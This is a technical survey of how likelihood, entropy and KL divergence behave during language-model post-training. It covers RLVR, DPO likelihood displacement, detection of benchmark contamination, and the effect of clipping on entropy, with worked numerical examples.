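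Low perplexity under the base model isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Sampling the base model at a lower temperature also produces text that is more likely under the base model, without any training.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the pattern to on-policy sampling. Consider a model that chooses among whole answers and whose logits training can adjust directly. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of answer $i$ is

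$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The factor $\pi_i$ is there because the model rarely samples, and so rarely learns from, an improbable answer. Take the earlier example of four answers, in which B and C were both correct with base probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15. The average reward is 0.45, so the gradient is 0.165 for B and 0.083 for C. After one step of size 1, B is 2.17 times as probable as C instead of twice as probable, and the gap keeps widening with further steps. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 2. These runs had no penalty, so nothing worked against the drift.

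The same account predicts which problems benefit. The base model already gave correct solutions a high likelihood on problems where accuracy improved, and a low likelihood on problems where it fell. Nguyen and colleagues compared the problems with the largest changes, which meant only three in each direction on the two smallest benchmarks, so most of the evidence comes from the larger test sets.

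### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely, as Lambert noted. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and reproduced it with a single prompt that asked whether the model would make a certain statement. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO with one preferred token and one rejected token as the possible answers.

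In one set of runs, OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never". The largest drop in the probability of "No" during training was from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over the runs. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, although nothing in the training pair favoured it.

This can happen because the model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a feature vector with that token's own vector. DPO moves the feature vector along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens whose vectors align best with the difference gain the most.

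Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how plain the word is. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving the feature vector one unit along it changes the logit of "No" by −1 + 1 = 0, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. Starting from probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO proceeds like this:

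| Units moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.24 | under 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The loss depends only on the probability of "No" relative to "Never", which rises at every step, so the loss keeps improving. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels their shared meaning and leaves a direction that happens to point towards "Yes".

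Razin and colleagues found the same geometry in real token vectors, which have thousands of coordinates. For all six combinations of model and token pair they measured, the part of the difference at right angles to the preferred token's vector was longer than the part along it. They also proved that in this single-prompt setting the preferred token can't lose probability if training changes the token vectors but not the feature vector. The theory simplifies by treating feature vectors as free parameters, when in a real network they all depend on shared weights.

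The reported drops are the largest between any two training steps, so they don't always describe the final model. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at one stage but finished well above where it started.

The experiment on refusals matters more in practice. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused many unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more using DPO. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not so that refusals could be preferred. For over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model broke the tie and DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over the other. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly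 on the test prompts.

To predict which pairs cause the problem, they add up the feature vectors at each position of the preferred response, giving $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected response, giving $H^-$. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on general preference data, training on subsets with higher scores reduced the log-probability of preferred responses more. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was not a useful predictor. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but helped less. The effect of filtering is fairly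 strong evidence that pairs of similar responses cause the harm, at least for models of this size.

Displacement is often harmless. DPO improves many models on general benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the lost probability usually went to bad responses. Neither the preferred response's likelihood nor the training loss can be used to distinguish harmless displacement from harmful displacement, so someone has to read what the model writes after training.

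### One behaviour, many wordings

In the OLMo-1B runs that preferred "No" over "Never", the probability of " no" had risen by 0.40 by step 100 and that of " No" by 0.44, both with a leading space. Most of the model's probability was then on disagreement. But a tokenizer treats these as different tokens from "No", so anyone tracking only "No" would have concluded that the model had almost stopped disagreeing.

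Longer answers have the same problem on a larger scale. The probability of a behaviour $B$ after a prompt $x$ is a sum over every response that counts as an instance of it:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)$$

A model might refuse a request 30% of the time, opening with "I can't", "I cannot" or "Sorry" with a probability of 0.10 each. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.58 and 0. "I can't" has become five times less likely, but the refusal rate has doubled to 60%. Reinforcement learning is especially likely to cause this kind of shift because tuned models settle on particular wordings, as the anchor spans illustrate.

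Multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token and take the most probable letter as the model's answer. This works for a base model when the prompt ends with "Answer:", but a tuned model may be more likely to begin with "The" or "Let's". Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.001, "B" 0.002 and "The" almost all the rest. Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1 gives B a score of 67%, even though the letters together received only 0.3% of the model's probability. The sentence that begins with "The" may well end by choosing A.

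A model that reasons first creates a further gap. Its chance of giving answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

where $c$ runs over all the chains of reasoning it might write. Scoring the letters straight after the question measures what the model would answer without reasoning. Scoring them after one chain measures $P(a \mid x, c)$ for that chain, which is often close to 1 by then. Neither number is the left-hand side. A change in option scores after RLVR could therefore reflect a new preference among the answers, a new way of starting a response, or a habit of working the problem out first.

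The sums are too large to compute, but they can be estimated by sampling full responses and classifying them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did to measure calibration. With 100 samples and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. Option scores remain useful when the options hold nearly all of the probability, which can be checked by adding up their probabilities. Even then, it is worth comparing the scores with a sample of written answers.

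### Detecting test questions in the training data

Researchers also commonly use likelihood to check whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data. Text that a model has trained on by imitation tends to have unusually low perplexity, so a detector can flag test items whose perplexity is too low. Researchers grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen training item a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen item. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

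*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares leaking test problems through SFT and through RLVR on the same model, Qwen2-7B. The experiment mixed 64 problems from MATH-500 into 640 training prompts and held back another 64. The loss on the reference solutions gave an AUROC of 0.491 before training, 0.661 after one epoch of SFT and 0.908 after two. The gap in loss between leaked and unseen problems was 0.16 nats after SFT and below 0.01 nats after RLVR.

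RLVR still affected how well the model solved the leaked problems. After training, it solved 17.0% of them and 8.8% of the unseen ones, whereas the two rates had been less than a percentage point apart before. Because there were so few problems, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points, so the effect may be small. The loss on reference solutions also changed, but by the same amount for leaked and unseen problems, so the detector could not use it to distinguish them.

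The failure occurs because the reference solution in RLVR supplies only a final answer for the checking program, so there is no fixed text that the model should have memorised. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise finds that exposure shows up in how a model behaves when given the prompt more than in how well it fits a target text.

One could instead look for leaked problems by measuring the perplexity of the model's own responses. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted several likelihood detectors in this way and report that the detectors did little better than guessing. Reinforcement learning makes a model confident on many problems, including ones it never saw in training, so confidence alone doesn't identify the leaked ones.

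Their alternative, Self-Critique, tests whether a model can leave its usual path:

1. The model answers the problem, always taking its most probable token.
2. It then sees that answer along with an instruction to solve the problem differently.
3. The detector records the entropy at each token of both answers and computes the cosine similarity of the two sequences, padding the shorter one with zeros.
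4. It multiplies the similarity by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, so answers of 200 and 400 tokens have their score halved.

A high score suggests that the model kept to the same approach despite the instruction, as expected if reinforcement learning had repeatedly rewarded that approach. Tao and colleagues report AUROC improvements of up to 30% over the other detectors. They tested on two synthetic logic tasks and on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with half of each year's problems leaked into training. A year of AIME has 30 problems, so each AIME comparison involves 15 leaked and 15 unseen problems. With so few problems, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The logic tasks are better evidence, because freshly generated puzzles can't have appeared in pretraining. The method needs the model's next-token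 probabilities as well as its text, which limits its use on closed models.

Other detectors look for different traces:

- *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for reasoning that converges on a common structure, and tests the idea on released models such as DAPO-Qwen-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose training data are public.
- *LaRA* (2026) compares a model's internal representations layer by layer. Its leaked items come from each model's own RL training set, while the unseen items are 30 problems from AIME 2026. A detector might therefore pick up differences between the two sources as well as exposure to training.

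Reinforcement learning can also hide an earlier leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) contaminated models during SFT, where existing detectors could find the leak, and then applied GRPO using only clean data. The log-probabilities of leaked and unseen items grew more alike and detection got worse, but scores on six benchmarks remained inflated by 7.14% on average. More SFT did not hide the leak in the same way, so ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation. Clipping seems to cause much of the effect, since the average detection score fell by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 without it. A clean result from a likelihood detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model never trained on the test.

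### Where likelihood works well

Likelihood is at its most reliable when the question concerns particular texts that researchers chose before training. Nguyen and colleagues used it this way to study forgetting. They had the base model write four solutions to each training problem, kept those texts fixed, and followed the log-probability of the correct ones during RLVR. It declined steadily. They then compared pairs of checkpoints on the test problems. The more the later checkpoint had lowered the probability of the earlier one's correct solutions, the more pass@128 tended to fall. (Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.)

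They followed this correlation with an intervention, a modified training method that skipped problems the model already solved with its most probable answer and added a loss that penalised it for forgetting the base model's solutions. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%, while the modified method raised it to 71.7%. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same for both methods. The log-probability of the old solutions also fell less with the modified method. Because the method changed two things, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing forgetting. However, the likelihood measurement had pointed to a problem that did not show up in single-attempt accuracy.

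For DPO, it is useful to record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, because the difference between them, which many training logs display, increases in both healthy and unhealthy runs. If the preferred responses are losing probability, that is a reason to sample from the model before training further.

Likelihood can also be used to measure changes in replies that are too rare to sample. Suppose training raises the probability of one specific harmful reply from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A thousand samples from the tuned model would probably not include that reply, but a single pass through each model measures the hundredfold increase exactly. The reply's probability under the tuned model is also a lower bound on how often that model would produce harm of that kind, since other wordings can only add to the total.

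## What entropy can and cannot show

Most reinforcement learning logs include a curve of the model's entropy, which takes no reference text or judge to compute. Entropy measures only how widely a model spreads its probability, so it can stay the same while the model's preferences reverse. It also depends on the text the model is reading and on training algorithm settings unrelated to the reward. These limits apply to the steep fall in entropy often seen during RLVR, which people tend to interpret as the model becoming more certain or less varied.

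### Token entropy, sequence entropy and the branching factor

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position. Training logs usually average it over all positions in a batch of responses. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it equals the sum of the expected token entropies $H_t$:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

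The branching factor converts entropy into a number of options per step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it for responses of $N$ tokens as

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

If the branching factor $B$ is 3, the model is on average as uncertain as if it chose among three equally likely tokens at every step. The formula resembles the one for perplexity, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, while $B$ describes the text the model itself would write.

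Average token entropy and sequence entropy can move in opposite directions. Suppose token entropy is 1 nat for the first 100 tokens of a response and 0.2 nats after that. A 200-token response has a sequence entropy of 120 nats, an average of 0.6 nats per token and a branching factor of 1.8. If training makes responses 1,000 tokens long and changes nothing else, sequence entropy rises to 280 nats, while the average falls to 0.28 nats per token and the branching factor falls to 1.3.

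Entropy often declines within a response. Yang and colleagues found this in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the start of a response with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. The decline therefore seems to come largely from the model conditioning on its own text, while tuning seems to affect mainly the level of entropy and how fast it declines.

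Entropy also depends on how the text was sampled. Yang and colleagues dropped the least likely tokens, up to about 10% of the probability at each step. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the entropy of the Llama-3.1-70B base model stayed roughly flat over a continuation at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. Differences in sampling may be why Cao and colleagues saw a different pattern, in which base models became more uncertain relative to their loss as text went on.

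Dropping unlikely tokens also changes the measurement. When training moves the probabilities of three tokens from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the exponential of the entropy falls from 2.8 to 1.5. If the calculation keeps only the top 90% of the probability, the exponential falls from 2.8 to 1.0, because only one token remains after training.

All three measures treat different wordings as different outcomes. A model that gives the same answer in ten equally likely wordings has a sequence entropy of at least 2.3 nats, even though the content never varies. To measure variety of content, G. and Lindsey gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 completions per prompt and counted the topics. The instruction-tuned model covered fewer topics than the base model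 on all eight prompts, so its content had become less varied as well as its wording.

### The same entropy with a different preference

Swapping the probabilities of two options leaves entropy unchanged, as the earlier three-token example showed. A model that went from refusing a request nine times out of ten to complying nine times out of ten would therefore have the same entropy over those two actions.

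Entropy can also stay the same during ordinary, successful training. In the earlier example with four answers, B and C were correct and the base model preferred A. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results for different values of $\beta$:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
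| β = 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| β = 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

At $\beta = 0.91$ the model answers correctly 71% of the time instead of 45%, and its entropy is the same as the base model's.

An approximation explains why entropy rises at first in this example. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, take it from Cui, Zhang and colleagues' *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). For one small update without clipping, where $A(y)$ is the advantage of response $y$,

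$$H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}} \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y),\, A(y)\big)$$

up to a factor for step size. Entropy falls when likely responses tend to earn more than unlikely ones. In the example, the most likely answer is wrong and the covariance is −0.13, so the first updates raise entropy. A model that is already good at a task usually gives its right answers more probability than its wrong ones, which helps explain why entropy falls in so many RLVR runs.

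### Narrow outputs and the text-davinci-002 mistake

In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that its base model answered in many ways. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, described the pattern in an essay and attributed it to RLHF, but OpenAI had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and its answers also varied little. The pattern was real, but it appeared both with and without reinforcement learning, so the training method could not be inferred from it.

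Much of a model's narrowing can happen during SFT. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor at each stage of a public RLHF pipeline on a story-writing task. It was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after SFT, and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm from which GRPO derives. In terms of average entropy, SFT accounts for 87% of the fall from the base model to the PPO model. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on fresh samples preserved more variety.

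In the OLMo 2 family, the training stage that cuts the branching factor more depends on the model. In the 7B model, SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Because SFT comes first, it has more variety to remove, so these figures don't show what DPO would do on its own.

Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model toward opening phrases whose continuations are predictable even for the base model. To test this, they had the Llama-3-70B base model write responses, with the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the response, and the branching factor then dropped. This supports their hypothesis, but the procedure overrides the base model where its predictions are uncertain, so the procedure itself may cause some of the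 drop.

### Whose text the model is reading

A model's entropy depends on the text it is measured on. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a median token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on web text, according to G. and Lindsey. Across several model families, they report that entropy is 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own output than on other text. However, the two texts in the Llama comparison differ in kind of writing and formatting as well as in author. Only the chat text included the template that marks the assistant's turn.

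To separate these factors, researchers had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 questions, then had every model read all five sets of answers. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictable text would not explain this, because every reader should then have had low entropy on that model's answers. Presenting text as the assistant's turn lowered Llama's entropy further. The Llama base model's entropy on the same answers barely depended on which model wrote them, and formatting had only a modest effect.

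The advantage for a model's own text was near zero at about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Even 0.4 nats is small compared with the 1.72-nat difference between the two medians for Llama, so most of that difference probably comes from the kind of writing and the template. The comparison is inexact because the advantage is a difference between averages, not medians.

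The same test on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 checkpoints shows when the effect appeared:

- The base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text.
- After SFT, entropy was lower on its own text only when the text appeared as the assistant's turn. Elsewhere it was higher.
- After DPO, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats tested.
- RLVR modestly widened the gap.

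SFT and DPO were therefore enough to produce the effect, even though neither requires training a model on text it has just sampled. Low entropy on a model's own responses does not, by itself, show that the model was trained with reinforcement learning. G. and Lindsey leave open whether on-policy training could produce a different form of the effect.

They describe the result as implicit recognition, meaning that the model's outputs differ depending on whether it wrote the context. Part of the explanation may be simpler. A model's own samples rarely contain tokens that it finds very unlikely, and low surprise tends to be followed by low entropy. To test this, G. and Lindsey added one token to a fixed context and compared the entropy before it, $H$, with the entropy after it, $H'$. If the token's surprise is $S = -\log p$, the results roughly fit

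$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + b$$

When a model samples its own tokens, the expected surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages to zero. The constant $b$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token no more surprising than expected. The chat measurements cover only the point where a response begins, so the constant may not apply throughout a response.

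An intervention by G. and Lindsey supports the idea that surprise influences output entropy. Entropy rose when they shifted Llama's internal activations towards the pattern associated with surprising input, and fell when they shifted them towards the pattern for unsurprising input. Shifting activations along the patterns that tracked entropy itself had almost no effect.

A comparison of a base model with its tuned version should therefore measure the entropy of both models on text from each. Suppose the base model's entropy is 1.2 nats on its own text and 0.7 on the tuned model's text, and the tuned model's entropy is 0.4 on its own text. Entropy fell by 0.8 nats, but 0.5 of that came from a change in what the model writes, since the base model's entropy is also lower on the tuned model's text. Repeated phrasing, such as the anchor spans that Li and colleagues found, could cause such a change.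 The other 0.3 nats came from sharper predictions on the same text. Comparing the two models on the base model's text instead could give a different split, so all four values are worth reporting.

### Clipping changes entropy even when the reward is random

Researchers can remove the reward's information by running GRPO with rewards decided by a coin flip. Likely and unlikely responses then earn the same reward on average, so the covariance in the approximation is zero and entropy should barely change. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that entropy still falls in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, and they attribute the fall to clipping.

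Clipping's upper limit applies to tokens with positive advantage and its lower limit to tokens with negative advantage. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, with limits of 20% in both directions. The dominant token can't reach the upper limit, which would be a probability above 1, but a rare token reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore blocks gains only for rare tokens, which lowers entropy. A rare token reaches the lower limit at 0.008, whereas the dominant token would have to fall to 0.776. The lower limit therefore mostly blocks further losses for rare tokens, which raises entropy.

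Park and colleagues prove a version of this for two simplified algorithms. In one of them, when rewards are random, the expected change in entropy after a small step is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) - p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability of drawing a token that has passed the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprise of such tokens. The other two symbols are the same quantities for the upper limit. If $H$ is 0.5 nats and the affected tokens have probabilities near 0.01, their surprise is about 4.6 and both brackets equal about 4.1. Entropy then rises or falls depending on which limit a drawn token is more likely to have passed. With both limits at the common setting of 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect in their experiments.

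The proof requires one token to have nearly all the probability, which is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning and at 92% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues started from a network with random weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities, clipping caused no such drift.

The simplified algorithms also treat each context separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters across contexts. Park and colleagues therefore took one ordinary training step on Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and took a second step from that copy under each combination of limits. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and adding the upper limit lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016 nats. These changes are small, but a training run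 repeats them over hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards and found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The rise comes from a smaller effect that the covariance formula leaves out. Consider a model that chooses between two answers, and suppose a random update moves the log-odds by 1 in either direction:

| Starting probabilities | After the two possible updates | Entropy before | Average entropy after |
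|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 73:27 or 27:73 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 95:5 | 98:2 or 87:13 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

When two answers are equally likely, an update towards either one lowers entropy. When one answer is much likelier, an update towards the rare answer adds more entropy than an update towards the common one removes. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for small updates, the combined effect changes from a fall to a rise when the likelier answer has a probability of about 0.82. Most positions in a language model's output are more lopsided than that, which fits the rise in entropy they observed.

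When the rewards are real, both the reward and clipping affect entropy. Park and colleagues' model had higher entropy without the upper limit than with ordinary clipping, but its entropy still fell during training. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rise during RLVR. Taking more gradient steps on each batch made entropy fall faster with the 20% limit and rise faster with the 28% limit. Entropy can therefore rise in one run and fall in another even when the model, data and reward are the same.

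The two groups working on clipping disagree about why random rewards sometimes improve test scores. Park and colleagues suggest that lower entropy may be the main effect of such training and may in turn affect reasoning. Chen and colleagues object that their runs without clipping often gained accuracy while entropy rose. Park and colleagues also saw entropy fall in Llama and Olmo models, but the earlier study that popularised random rewards found little or no gain for those models. Together, the experiments suggest that a fall in entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain. Removing clipping is also risky. Without it, one of Chen and colleagues' models improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps and then collapsed when its gradients exploded.

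### Variety among right and wrong answers

High entropy can mean that a model knows many ways to solve a problem or many ways to get it wrong. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose effective entropy, which counts only responses that pass a correctness check. With $r(y)$ equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one,

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\, \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

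Fu and colleagues illustrate the need for effective entropy with an RLVR method that reduces the influence of improbable tokens. After about 150 steps, the method's token entropy rose sharply while its accuracy levelled off or declined. Its effective entropy stayed below that of a method that simply rewarded entropy. They take this as a sign that the extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

However, effective entropy mixes correctness with variety, as Fu and colleagues themselves point out. If $Z$ is the total probability of correct responses and $H_{\text{correct}}$ is the entropy among correct responses alone, then

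$$H_{\text{eff}} = Z\, H_{\text{correct}} - Z \log Z$$

Long solutions can have a sequence entropy of many nats, so the first term usually dominates. If $H_{\text{correct}}$ stays at 100 nats while accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, effective entropy rises from 40.4 to 60.3, even though correct solutions are no more varied. Longer correct solutions can also raise effective entropy, because sequence entropy adds up over tokens. The low effective entropy in their illustration may therefore partly reflect the method's low accuracy.

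Fu and colleagues dealt with this by also measuring variety among a fixed number of correct solutions. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that rewards effective entropy, using a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Each method produced 32 solutions per problem, and 441 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 had at least eight correct solutions from both. For each of these problems, they drew eight correct solutions from each method, removed the final answers and used a separate model to group the solutions by mathematical strategy. Ordinary GRPO produced an average of 2.31 strategies per problem and the modified version 2.68, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.24 to 0.50.

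This is better evidence of useful variety than either entropy measure, because higher accuracy alone can't produce it. But it covers only problems that both models could solve repeatedly, and it depends on how the software groups solutions by strategy. When checked against pairs of solutions that two mathematicians had labelled, the software was right about 88% of the pairs it judged to share a strategy, and it found 84% of the pairs that did share one.

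### Where entropy is informative

Within a training run, entropy is a good indicator of variety. Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a model's entropy and the diversity of its responses during RLVR. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits and found that runs with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32, but that entropy had no clear relation to average accuracy.

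An intervention on a 7-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. Removing the upper clipping limit raised average pass@32 across four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy went from 38.0% to 38.2%. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the standard deviation of pass@32 between runs was nearly 3 points.

Low entropy can also be a warning sign of overconfidence. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. Changing the training objective to lower entropy further made the problem worse, while rewarding entropy lessened the problem.

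The branching factor helps explain why tuned models are less sensitive to sampling settings. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped dropping unlikely tokens. On science and mathematics questions, the accuracy of the Llama-3-70B base model fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. But a low branching factor doesn't guarantee stable answers. Two distilled DeepSeek models of 8 and 70 billion parameters both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of single-answer accuracy was 27.1 points for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger one. The branching factor is an average over all tokens, so it can be low even when the answer depends on a few uncertain choices.

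Cui and colleagues make the strongest claim for entropy. They fitted the relation between average token entropy $H$ and benchmark performance $R$ during training with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The exponential of average token entropy is essentially the branching factor, so performance rises in a straight line as the effective number of options shrinks. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, performance is 0.34 at an entropy of 0.6 nats and can't exceed 0.50, its value when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that these runs buy performance with entropy and stop improving when it runs out.

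The relation may describe runs in which nobody controls entropy, but it doesn't hold in general. Jin and colleagues added a reward for entropy that applied only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first and then returned to roughly that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed the accuracy of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed. Across their runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark and 0.09 on MATH-500. Entropy therefore can't replace a performance test, and the ceiling in the formula is not a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

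Entropy is safest to interpret within one run, measured on the same prompts, at matching positions in the response and with the same sampling settings. A steep fall under these conditions is good evidence that responses are becoming less varied, and a reason to check pass@k before training further. Differences in entropy between runs may come from clipping, the number of gradient steps or response length. When one released model has lower entropy than another, researchers can't tell from entropy alone which training stage caused the difference. To learn which answers gained probability, they have to compare the two models' probabilities for those answers or read samples from both.

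## How far the model has moved

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a model by computing the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point. Unlike entropy, which describes one model at a time, KL divergence reflects a reversal of preferences, but it gives only the size of the change. Its value also depends on whose text researchers use and how they estimate it.

### The two directions of divergence

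Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$, averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over text the tuned model generates. RLHF's penalty uses this direction. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over text the base model generates.

Suppose the base model shows some behaviour in 10% of its responses, and training cuts that to one in a million without changing the relative proportions of the other responses. Forward KL is then 1.06 nats and reverse KL only 0.11. If training instead raises a behaviour from one in a million to 10%, the two values swap. Forward KL is therefore better at detecting lost behaviours and reverse KL at detecting new ones, which is a good reason to report both.

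Both values are averages over a set of prompts, so they don't show whether a model tuned on mathematics has moved far on equations but hardly at all on poetry. Some comparisons instead average the next-token divergence over a fixed text, such as an encyclopedia article. This measures how much the model's predictions changed on that text, but not the divergence between the two models' responses, because neither model wrote the text.

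### Estimating divergence from samples

The plain estimate of reverse KL is the average log-ratio over sampled responses. In the earlier example with four answers and $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratio is 0.65 for the correct answers B and C and −1.35 for the wrong answers A and D. The average is 0.36 nats, but a single sample gives a negative estimate 14% of the time, although the true divergence can't be negative. *MDPO* (2025) warns that subtracting a negative estimate from the reward during training increases the model's reward.

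Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described alternatives that are never negative. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response $y$ from the tuned model, the three common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

In the four-answer example they behave like this:

| Estimator | Value for B or C | Value for A or D | Average | Standard deviation |
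|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.65 | −1.35 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| $k_2$ | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| $k_3$ | 0.17 | 1.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The second estimator has low variance but is biased. The third is unbiased because $\rho - 1$ averages to zero over the tuned model's samples, and here the third estimator also has lower variance than the plain log-ratio.

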